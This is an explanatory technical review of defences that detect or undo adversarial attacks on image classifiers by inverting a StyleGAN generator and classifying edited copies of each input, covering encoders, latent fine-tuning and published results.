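# Defending image classifiers with edited copies made by GAN inversion

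## Adversarial images, edited copies and the StyleGAN generator

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a digit, a kind of animal or a person's name. A small, deliberate change to the picture, often too faint to see, can make the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call the changed picture an *adversarial example* and have looked for defences for more than a decade. One family of defences uses a generative model, a network that makes images, to produce altered copies of each incoming picture, and then compares the labels the classifier gives them.

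In *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) took a face from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public set of 70,000 portraits at 1024 × 1024 pixels, and attacked it so that a face-recognition network mistook person 0 for person 2. They then generated copies of the clean and attacked photographs in which the person smiles a little more or a little less. Every copy of the clean photograph kept the label 0. Nearly all copies of the attacked photographs lost the false label 2, and some of them went back to 0.

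A person who smiles slightly more is still the same person, so a correct label should stay the same after the edit. The attacker searched for pixel changes that work on one exact image, and that search did not require them to work on an edited copy. The test relies on this intuition, which no theorem guarantees. It also assumes that the copy resembles the photograph and that the person is still recognisable after the edit.

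Attacks of this kind have occurred outside computer-vision benchmarks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs, autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes, and people wearing glasses who were misidentified in high-security settings.

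### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

Let $C$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its true label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image $x'$ for which the distance $\|x'-x\|$ is small and $C(x') \neq y$. The attack is *targeted* if the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$, as with the portrait.

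The permitted distance is the *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$, and two ways of measuring it dominate the literature:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The index $i$ runs over all the colour values in the image, which usually lie between 0 and 1. An $L_\infty$ budget caps the change to each value, but the attacker can change any number of values. An $L_2$ budget caps the combined size of the changes, so a large change in one place leaves less for the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ (eight of the 255 brightness steps) and 0.5 in $L_2$ (*VanillaBench*, Bunzel 2026). On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255.

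These figures do not convert into one another easily. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. On a 1024 × 1024 portrait, the same change to every value produces a distance of about 56. Both measures are used to approximate how different two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rely on earlier work that found them reasonable approximations, and add that no such measure is perfect. Adding a slight smile to a portrait changes whole patches of pixels and would usually exceed any of these budgets, though the person would still be recognizable.

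Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes have an effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift per input stays tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour portrait at full resolution has over three million inputs.

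This explanation casts doubt on the intuition about the smile. In a purely linear model, the perturbation changes the output by the same amount whatever image it is added to, so it would still mislead the classifier if the smiling copy preserved it. The defence would then work only because the generator loses or distorts the perturbation while copying the face. Real networks are not purely linear, and the portrait demonstration does not show how much of the effect comes from the edit and how much from the copying.

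Four attacks turn up again and again in tests of these defences:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel value once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the classifier's error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and goes back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better.
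- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) also seeks a minimal change, by trading the size of the perturbation against its success in misleading the classifier.

*Standard accuracy* is the share of clean test images that a classifier labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Testing with a weak attack overestimates the classifier's true resistance, and even a strong attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a better attack may exist.

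The most widely studied way of raising robust accuracy is *adversarial training*, which puts attacked images with their correct labels into the training data. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for its loss (a measure of error) and $\mathcal{S}$ for the perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation $\delta$; the outer minimum is the training that tries to keep the error low all the same. It costs standard accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $L_\infty$ budget reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. A defence that leaves the classifier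 alone and works on the incoming image does not have to pay this price in the same way, and that is part of the appeal of edited copies.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had already tried some kind of adaptive attack. The portrait demonstration is the easier case, in which the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the copies. Wang and colleagues also consider an attacker who aims only at the detector, and an adaptive attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.

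### From GANs to StyleGAN

The copies come from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to attacks on a classifier. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The photographs do not need labels. After training, similar codes give similar-looking images, so a small change to a code makes a small edit to the picture.

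Most work on edited copies uses StyleGAN or its successor StyleGAN2. In an ordinary GAN, the latent code enters at the first layer and reaches later layers only through the layers before them. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, whose generator starts from a grid of learned numbers that is the same for every image and uses the code to adjust each layer separately.

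It works as follows. The program draws a random vector $z$ of 512 numbers. A *mapping network* of eight layers turns $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, also of 512 numbers. The image itself takes shape in a *synthesis network*, which for 1024 × 1024 pictures has 18 layers: two at a resolution of 4 × 4, two at 8 × 8, and so on up to full size. At each layer a small learned transformation computes a *style* from $w$, consisting of a scale $s_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for every feature map $h_i$. (A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some visual feature is present at each place.) The style acts through *adaptive instance normalisation*, or AdaIN:

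$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h_i) = s_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu(h_i)}{\sigma(h_i)} + b_i.$$

The fraction resets the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the style then gives it a new strength and level. Each layer removes the previous strengths before setting its own, so each style controls only one convolution (the filtering step of a layer). This is why changing the code at some layers affects only some aspects of the picture.

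The mapping network converts $z$ to $w$ because straight directions in the space of $w$ come closer to changing one attribute at a time, which helps an editor add a smile while keeping the same face. The vector $z$ has to follow a fixed random distribution, and the images have to follow the training photographs. If those photographs include no long-haired men, for example, the space of $z$ must bend so that no region of it produces them, and "longer hair" is no longer a straight direction. No fixed distribution constrains $w$, so the mapping network can undo much of this warping.

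Each layer also receives *noise inputs*, grids of random numbers that supply incidental detail such as the placement of individual hairs, stubble, freckles and pores. When Karras and colleagues resampled the noise but kept the same code, the pose and identity did not change. A faithful copy of a real photograph may still need suitable noise to reproduce its freckles and stray hairs.

StyleGAN2 repaired a flaw in this design. Most StyleGAN images contained a blob resembling a water droplet, visible at least in the inner feature maps, and Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced it to AdaIN. Normalising each map on its own destroys information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. The generator, they suggest, had learned to smuggle that information through by making one huge local spike that dominated the statistics.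 Their replacement applies the style to the convolution weights instead. With $v_{ijk}$ for the weight from input map $i$ to output map $j$ at filter position $k$, the new weights are

$$v'_{ijk} = s_i\,v_{ijk}, \qquad v''_{ijk} = \frac{v'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (v'_{ijk})^2}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step (modulation) sets the strengths and the second (demodulation) brings the output back to its expected scale, without measuring the actual maps. The droplets disappeared. StyleGAN2 also adds noise and offsets outside the part of the layer that the style controls, which makes their effect more predictable.

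StyleGAN2 also adds a training penalty, *path length regularisation*, that matters more for copying photographs. It encourages a step of a given size in $w$ to change the image by a similar amount wherever the step begins. The resulting generator is smoother, and Karras and colleagues found that recovering the code of a given image was much easier with it.

### What the layers control, and the spaces W and W+

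Karras and colleagues worked out what each part of the network controls by copying the styles of one generated face into another at selected layers.

| Group | Layers | Resolutions | What it controls in a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1–4 | 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
| Middle | 5–8 | 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | Smaller facial features, details of hair style, eyes open or closed |
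| Fine | 9–18 | 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 | Colour scheme and fine texture |

The boundaries between coarse, middle and fine codes are a convention. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, count the first four codes as coarse, the next six as middle and the rest as fine. They avoid editing the middle group because doing so can change the identity of the object. Wang and colleagues place facial expression in the middle layers, so even adding a smile, the standard example of a harmless edit, involves layers that can change identity.

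In normal use, StyleGAN sends the same $w$ to all 18 layers. The space of such codes is **W**. A user can also send a different vector to each layer, and Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) named the larger space of these codes **W+** in *Image2StyleGAN*. A code in W has 512 numbers, and a code in W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216. With the original StyleGAN, Abdal and colleagues could reproduce real photographs acceptably only with codes in W+.

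W+ is so flexible that a generator trained only on human faces could also reproduce cats and cars, so a good match does not prove that the code describes the picture in any sensible way. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two such images, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjecture that the early layers still produce a face and the later ones cover it. Editing such a code may give odd results.

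Papers use different spaces, and their notation can obscure which one. Chai and colleagues write plain $w$ for what Abdal and colleagues call W+. Wang and colleagues describe a single code of 512 numbers for a full-size face, which corresponds to W.

### From photograph to edited copies

A photograph from a camera comes without a latent code, so the defence has to find one. This is *GAN inversion*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, a survey of the field, define it as the search for the code whose generated image lies closest to the given one:

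$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathcal{L}(G(w), x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between two images. Their survey also records that interest has shifted from GANs to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps. The defences with edited copies grew up around StyleGAN, and its layered code is what makes their edits easy to control.

In symbols, an image passes through the whole defence like this:

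$$x \;\rightarrow\; w' = E(x) \;\rightarrow\; w^* \;\rightarrow\; \hat{w} \;\rightarrow\; G(\hat{w}) \;\rightarrow\; C(G(\hat{w})).$$

The *encoder* $E$, a separate network, estimates the code in one pass and gives $w'$. *Latent fine-tuning* then adjusts this estimate for the individual image, typically over several hundred steps, to produce $w^*$. The image $G(w^*)$, before any edit, is the *reconstruction*. To edit it, the defence may add a small multiple of a *style axis* $a$, a direction along which one attribute such as smiling changes, so that $\hat{w} = w^* + \gamma a$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. It may instead use *style mixing*, which replaces the code at some layers with that of another image. The generator turns $\hat{w}$ into an *edited copy*, and the classifier labels it. The defender can repeat these steps with other values of $\gamma$, or other images to mix in, to make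 as many copies as time allows.

The attacked portrait $x$ already contains the perturbation when it reaches the encoder, and the defence has no access to the clean original. Fine-tuning brings the reconstruction closer to the attacked image, including its perturbation. This improves the likeness of the face but may weaken the defence.

An adaptive attacker wants to compute how each pixel of $x$ influences the final labels. The long chain makes this harder because it includes a lengthy optimisation and random choices, but Tramèr and colleagues describe two standard ways round these obstacles. In *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simple function for the difficult part when computing gradients. If that part only cleans the image, the substitute can often be a function that returns its input unchanged. *Expectation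 over transformation* (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Researchers have used the edited copies in three ways. For *detection*, the defence computes the *consistency*, the share of copies whose predicted label matches that of the input, and treats a low value as a sign of attack. For *label recovery*, it tries to identify the correct class, either from the reconstruction or by averaging the classifier's outputs over several copies. Chai and colleagues studied such averaging on ordinary photographs, with no attacker, to improve standard accuracy. For *training*, researchers give each copy the label of its original and train the classifier on the copies, hoping to make it harder to fool.

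The harm from an edit that changes an image's true label depends on how the copies are used. A detector can tolerate a few bad copies if its threshold allows for them, and averaging over bad and good copies reduces the effect of the bad ones. In training, the classifier learns a wrong label from a copy that no longer shows the right person or object.

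## Recovering a latent code with an encoder

Training a GAN produces a generator that turns codes into images, but nothing that turns images back into codes. The discriminator takes in an image but returns only a score for how real it looks. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invert and Defend* that an exact inverse is impossible. Different codes can produce the same image, so an image may not have a unique code. Many other images, including some of the GAN's own training photographs, have no code because the generator cannot produce them.

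The remaining option is to search for the code whose image comes closest. Gradient descent can start from a random code and improve it gradually, but the mismatch is *non-convex*, with many separate valleys, and descent ends in the nearest one. To remedy this, Lin and colleagues describe using several random restarts and tuning the step size and number of steps for each data set. The search is also slow. *Encoding in Style* (Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues, 2020) timed the method that Karras and colleagues published with StyleGAN2 at 182 seconds per face. At that pace, inverting the 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked faces on which Wang and colleagues tested their detector would take three weeks. Richardson and colleagues' encoder takes about a tenth of a second per face, or under 18 minutes for the whole set.

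Using an encoder moves most of the computation into training, which happens once. A defence can use the encoder's code directly, or it can start a shorter search from that code, which is called *hybrid* inversion. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) compares search alone, an encoder alone, and an encoder followed by search for cleaning attacked faces with StyleGAN2. Wang and colleagues chose an encoder followed by search, so that the search covers only a small region around the encoder's estimate.

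### The encoder in VASA

Wang and colleagues call their model VASA, loosely short for "inVertible Autoencoder based on the StyleGAN2 generator via Adversarial learning". Its encoder mirrors the generator layer by layer. Each generator layer uses a style derived from $w$ to set the strength of its feature maps. Each encoder layer records the mean and standard deviation of every feature map as that layer's style, then normalises the maps to remove these statistics before passing them to the next layer.

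With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the lists of means and standard deviations from encoder layer $i$, the code is

$$w' = \sum_i \big(A_i\,\mu_i + B_i\,\sigma_i\big),$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices of learned weights. A layer with 512 channels, for example, yields 1,024 statistics, which the two matrices convert into 512 numbers. The sum over all layers is the estimated code, a single vector for the whole face.

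Pidhorskyi, Adjeroh and Doretto (2020) introduced this design in *Adversarial Latent Autoencoders* (ALAE). They chose a linear combination because the styles in StyleGAN also depend linearly on $w$. In the original StyleGAN, AdaIN sets the mean and standard deviation of every feature map, and the encoder measures the same two quantities, so the two are closely symmetric. VASA's generator follows StyleGAN2 and adjusts only the standard deviation, so the means that the encoder measures no longer correspond directly to any of the generator's styles. They may still be informative, but symmetry is a weaker argument for the design here.

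For training, Wang and colleagues adopt the loss of BiGAN, an earlier GAN with an encoder attached. The discriminator $D$ judges pairs, each made up of an image and a code. Some pairs join a real photograph to the code that the encoder assigns it, and others join a generated image to the code that produced it. With a deterministic encoder and generator the loss is

$$\min_{G,E}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,E(x))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\log D(G(w),w)\big].$$

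Here $D$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the generator. Training the discriminator raises the expression, while training the generator and encoder lowers it by making the pairs harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues print a maximum in both places, evidently by mistake, since all three networks would then be trained toward the same goal. If the two kinds of pair became indistinguishable, the generator would have to reproduce each photograph from the code paired with it. The loss never compares a photograph with its reconstruction pixel by pixel.

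Updating every network at once is unstable, so the training alternates between three steps:

1. Update the discriminator and the encoder, holding the generator and the mapping network fixed.
2. Update the generator alone.
3. Update the generator and the encoder together, so that a code survives the trip through both.

Wang and colleagues give no formula for the third step. In ALAE, which has the same schedule, it is

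$$L = \big\| F(z) - E(G(F(z))) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $F$ is the mapping network. The program draws a random $z$, computes its $w$, generates an image, encodes that image and penalises the difference between the two codes. Pidhorskyi and colleagues prefer this to a comparison of pixels because moving a picture sideways by one pixel can cause a large pixel error, although its code should hardly change.

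VASA builds on ALAE and BiGAN, which give the encoder opposite roles. In ALAE the encoder is the front half of the discriminator and the two improve together, while in BiGAN it works against the discriminator. Wang and colleagues combine BiGAN's loss with ALAE's schedule without explaining which way the encoder's weights should move. This makes the first step hard to interpret, and anyone rebuilding VASA from the description would have to choose the direction themselves.

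Training used 20,000 clean images per data set and eight V100 GPUs. It took about six days for images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, four days at 512 × 512 and three at 256 × 256. A model trained on FFHQ can also be used for other face data sets, but cats and cars each need their own model. Wang and colleagues leave images of mixed subjects to future work.

Part of this computation comes from training the generator along with the encoder. *AE-StyleGAN* (2021) offers some support for joint training. An encoder trained jointly with the generator reproduced FFHQ faces faithfully, while one trained separately left noise and artefacts. The paper attributes this difference to the separate encoder failing to keep up with a generator that was still learning, which would not be a problem with a finished generator. Lin and colleagues object to joint training, arguing that changing a GAN's objective to accommodate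 an encoder harms the quality of its images.

### Encoders for a finished generator

A finished generator supplies unlimited training data for an encoder. Draw a code, generate the image, and the right answer for that image is already known. Chai and colleagues trained their encoder on such pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x,w,E) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}\big(x, G(E(x))\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}\big(w, E(x)\big).$$

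The image loss is the average pixel difference plus LPIPS, a distance that compares a trained vision network's responses to two pictures and matches human judgements of likeness better than pixel error does. The latent loss is the squared error between the true code and the estimate, and $\lambda$ is 1 during training. With the image loss alone, the encoder could return any code that produces a similar picture. The latent loss favours the code that actually produced the picture, which should keep the estimates among codes that the generator normally receives.

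GANs tend to produce centred objects, so Chai and colleagues first shift each photograph to centre its subject. This leaves a blank strip at the edge, which they mask out of the loss.

Their encoder's first estimate is rough. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, its reconstructions had an average LPIPS distance of 0.443 from the originals, and 50 steps of per-image search cut this to 0.252. Yet a smile classifier scored 92.2% on the rough reconstructions, against 93.6% on the original photographs. The rough reconstructions evidently preserve smiles, but preserving a person's identity is a harder test.

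An encoder trained only on generated images has never met a real photograph. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, address this in NaTra, a scheme for training classifiers on edited copies. Its encoder has two goals. One is to recover known codes from generated images:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big\|z - E(G(z))\big\|_2^2.$$

The other is to rebuild real photographs, whose codes nobody knows:

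$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\gamma_1 \big\|x - G(E(x))\big\|_2^2 + \gamma_2 \sum_l \big\|V_l(x) - V_l(G(E(x)))\big\|_1\Big].$$

$V_l$ is the response of layer $l$ in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the two parts. Each round of training updates the encoder twice, once per goal, while the generator stays frozen, and this avoids the instability that VASA needs its schedule to control. According to Lin and colleagues, a drawback of training on real photographs is that no code can reproduce a photograph outside the generator's range, and a squared pixel error then pushes the encoder towards codes that give blurry images.

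Richardson and colleagues noted that an encoder has already lost much of a face's fine detail by its last layer, whether it compresses the face into one vector or reads all 18 vectors of a W+ code from that layer. Their encoder, *pixel2style2pixel* (pSp), instead takes features from three depths of the network. The smallest and most abstract feature map supplies the first three vectors, the medium one the next four and the largest the remaining eleven. A separate small network produces each vector. The coarse layers of StyleGAN thus receive information about the whole face, and the fine layers receive information about texture.

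The pSp encoder predicts an offset from the average code $\bar{w}$, so the reconstruction is $G(E(x)+\bar{w})$. Its loss combines pixel error, LPIPS, a penalty that holds codes near the average, and an identity term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = 1 - \big\langle R(x),\, R(G(E(x)+\bar{w})) \big\rangle.$$

$R$ is ArcFace, a face-recognition network that describes each face by a vector, and the angle brackets denote the cosine similarity of two such vectors. To keep the evaluation separate from the training, Richardson and colleagues measured identity with another recognition network. These are their results on CelebA-HQ:

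| Method | Identity similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image search | 0.77 | 0.11 | 182.1 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.105 |
| pSp without the identity term | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.105 |
| W+ code read from the last layer | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.064 |
| W code read from the last layer | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.064 |
| ALAE | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.207 |

Removing the identity term cuts the similarity from 0.56 to 0.19 and leaves LPIPS unchanged. A reconstruction can therefore be just as close to the original by a general measure of likeness, even when a recognition network identifies it as a different person.

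This matters for VASA because its test on faces is identifying the person. VASA produces a W code, its published loss has no identity term, and the encoder it borrows comes last in the table. The comparison is not exact, since ALAE has its own generator based on the first StyleGAN and VASA uses a newer one. Still, it suggests that VASA relies heavily on the search after its encoder to produce a recognisable likeness.

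A different risk with a W+ encoder is that its codes can fall far from those used to train the generator. pSp limits this by penalising distance from the average code. Chen and colleagues describe a later encoder, e4e, that adds an adversarial constraint to keep its codes close to StyleGAN's native ones, which makes them easier to edit. The encoder with the best reconstruction may not be the best choice for a defence that edits the code.

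### InvGAN, an encoder built for defence

Lin and colleagues designed InvGAN for attacked images. Its predecessor, Defense-GAN, starts from random codes, searches for the generated image closest to the input, and classifies that image instead of the input. InvGAN uses an encoder to produce the starting code, and the encoder's structure mirrors the generator's.

The encoder needs no photographs at all, only the finished generator. This suits a hospital, say, that can release a GAN but not its patients' scans. Three losses guide the training, all computed on generated images:

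- The latent loss, $\|z - E(G(z))\|$, asks for the original code back.
- The image loss, $\max(\|G(z) - G(E(G(z)))\|, \eta)$, asks for a similar picture but stops pressing once the error falls below a tolerance $\eta$. Pushing pixel error all the way down tends to blur the result.
- The adversarial loss uses a new discriminator to tell first-generation images $G(z)$ from their reconstructions, which pushes the reconstructions to be equally sharp.

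Lin and colleagues also present a theorem that the encoder will, with high probability, approximately recover new codes if two conditions hold. It must approximately recover the sampled training codes, and small changes in a code must cause only limited changes in the code obtained after generating and re-encoding. The guarantee covers only images that the generator made, not photographs, whether clean or attacked. It also relies on each new code lying close to some training code, which takes an enormous sample when codes have many dimensions.

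The table gives the measured percentage of images classified correctly, with Defense-GAN first and InvGAN second in each pair. FGSM and C&W attack the classifier alone, while BPDA takes the defence into account.

| Data set | Clean, no defence | Clean | FGSM | C&W | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99 | 98 / 99 | 83 / 78 | 96 / 99 | 79 / 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92 | 81 / 88 | 34 / 28 | 80 / 87 | 59 / 71 |
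| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 44 / 66 | 43 / 60 | 44 / 58 | not reported |
| CelebA (faces) | 97 | 89 / 93 | 88 / 90 | 88 / 92 | not reported |

InvGAN does better everywhere except against the FGSM attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the attack budget was very large (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). The most worrying result in the table is for clean CIFAR-10 images, where the defence lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points because the GAN cannot reproduce such varied pictures well enough.

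These scores include 1,000 steps of search after the encoder. In a separate test on clean CIFAR-10 images with a simpler GAN, the classifier correctly labeled 59% of the reconstructions from the encoder alone, and 200 further steps of search did not change that figure. Search from random codes matched the pixels more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.03 against the encoder's 0.10, but its reconstructions were further off in content, and the classifier labeled only 44% of them correctly.

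Lin and colleagues measure run time as the number of search steps multiplied by the number of random restarts, because timings in seconds depend on the implementation. InvGAN needs only one start, and they found that its run time on clean Fashion-MNIST images was significantly shorter than Defense-GAN's.

### What an encoder does to an attacked image

Encoding should remove some of the perturbation. A code holds far fewer numbers than a full-size portrait, so the encoder has to discard nearly everything. It is trained to keep what distinguishes one clean face from another, which does not include faint, structured noise. Even if a trace of the noise reached the code, a generator trained on clean photographs would have trouble reproducing it.

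Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, make a more specific version of this argument for generators with layered codes. They reason that the features that determine the class usually affect the whole image and so are encoded in the coarse codes, while an attacker with a small pixel budget can alter only local detail, which is encoded in the fine codes. Changing a coarse code would take a large visible change that exceeds the budget. They assume that the codes the encoder recovers may still contain the attack, so their method blends these codes with freshly drawn ones, mostly at the levels that matter least for the class.

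An encoder is also a neural network, so it can be attacked in the same way as the classifier. The linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for classifiers applies equally to encoders. VASA relies on channel averages, which protect it only partly. Random noise largely cancels in an average over a million positions, but an attacker who knows the encoder can choose changes that all push the average in the same direction.

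Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) show in *UnGANable* that this works in practice. They want to protect portraits that people post online from being edited with a GAN. Their program looks for a "cloaked" version of a photograph that stays within a small $L_\infty$ distance of the original, but whose latent code and features in a vision network are as far as possible from the original's. If the cloak succeeds, inversion returns a face with a different identity.

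Li and colleagues tested cloaks on four GANs, including StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and found them effective against both hybrid inversion and search from a random code. The person making the cloak has access to the encoder in the strongest setting and only to a publicly available vision network in the weakest. Smoothing the image or running more search steps helped the inversion only slightly, so a search that starts from a misleading code does not reliably recover an accurate one. The experiments used $z$ codes, and the first experiment used generated images chosen because they were easy to invert, which favours the inversion.

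How much harm this does depends on how the defence uses the code. If it classifies the reconstruction, any sufficiently wrong code makes the classification wrong. A detector is harder to exploit, because a code that has drifted to an arbitrary face will probably give copies that disagree with the input's label, and the detector will flag the disagreement. To evade it, the attacker has to steer the encoder to a code whose copies consistently show the wrong person.

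Lin and colleagues tried attacks through their own encoder. In one, the attacker computes gradients through the encoder, generator and classifier as a single chain, skipping the search that the real defence performs between the encoder and generator. This attack lowered InvGAN's accuracy from 88% to 49% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 93% to 90% on CelebA. On MNIST, BPDA attacks had to erase parts of the pen strokes to succeed, whereas attacks on the undefended classifier mostly altered the background. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, BPDA produced such heavy noise that Lin and colleagues left its scores out of their comparison. They take this as a sign that small perturbations do not easily get through InvGAN. It could also mean that BPDA was badly suited to the task, and the success of the cloaks makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

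## Fine-tuning the code or the generator for a better match

An encoder uses the same weights for every image. Training adjusts these weights to minimize the average error over a whole data set, so it rejects changes that improve one portrait but make many others worse. The code for any single face is therefore a compromise, and the error is usually larger for faces outside the training set. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for refining each code separately in VASA.

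A defence can make the generated image look more like the photograph by adjusting the code, or by keeping the code fixed and adjusting the generator. Both methods take many rounds of gradient descent, which use up much of the time the encoder saved.

### Latent fine-tuning in VASA

The search in VASA starts at the encoder's estimate, $w_0 = E(x)$. It adjusts the 512 numbers of the code together with the noise maps that supply details such as freckles. For a full-size face there are 17 of these maps, one at 4 × 4 and two at each resolution from 8 × 8 to 1024 × 1024. With $b$ for the whole set of maps, the loss is

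$$L = \lambda_P\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(w,b),x\big) + \lambda_M\,\big\|G(w,b)-x\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\sum_{i,j} L_{i,j}.$$

The first two terms measure the mismatch between the generated image and the photograph, and the third is a penalty on the noise maps.

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. To compute it, a program feeds both images to a trained vision network and records the feature maps at several layers. At each position $p$ it scales the list of feature values to length 1, which gives $\hat f^{\,l}_p$ for layer $l$. It then compares the two images position by position:

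$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p \big\| c_l \odot \big(\hat f^{\,l}_p(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_p(x')\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

$N_l$ is the number of positions in layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $c_l$ weights each feature, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which distorted picture looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0. The VGG-16 term in NaTra's encoder loss is similar but simpler, since it sums absolute feature differences without fitted weights.

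VASA shrinks both images to 256 × 256 before computing LPIPS, and this removes much of the finest detail. Wang and colleagues don't mention shrinking the images for the squared error. If the squared error compares the full-size images, it is the part of the loss that most strongly favours matching the exact pixels, including any that an attacker has changed.

The search runs for 700 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales the step for each number by the size of its recent gradients. The learning rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.1 over the first 50 steps, stays there for 400, and falls to 0 along a cosine curve over the last 250. Karras and colleagues designed this schedule for StyleGAN2, where the search starts from the average code and takes 1,000 steps, so starting from an encoder saves VASA only 300 steps.

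VASA also copies a device that makes the encoder's head start smaller than it looks. During the first 350 steps the program adds random noise to the code whenever it evaluates the loss:

$$\tilde w = w + \mathcal{N}(0,\;0.05\,\sigma_w t^2),$$

where $t$ falls from 1 to 0 and $\sigma_w$ is the typical distance between a code and the average code. If $0.05\,\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation for each of the 512 numbers, the whole code moves by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 1.1$ times $\sigma_w$ at the start. The first images then come from codes about as far from the encoder's estimate as a typical face is from the average one. Such noise helps a search that starts from the average code to explore, but it makes less sense for one that starts close to the answer.

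### Why the noise maps need a penalty

The 17 noise maps contain about 2.8 million numbers, nearly as many as the photograph's 3.1 million, while the code has only 512. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the mismatch by storing the photograph in the noise maps while the code stays wrong. Karras and colleagues show that parts of the target picture do end up in the maps when the penalty is switched off. This would spoil an edited copy, because the edit changes only the code. If the edit added a smile, for example, the outline of the old mouth would remain in the noise maps.

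For a map $n$ with $r$ pixels on each side, the penalty is

$$L_{i,j} = \Big(\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{u,v} n(u,v)\,n(u-1,v)\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{u,v} n(u,v)\,n(u,v-1)\Big)^2.$$

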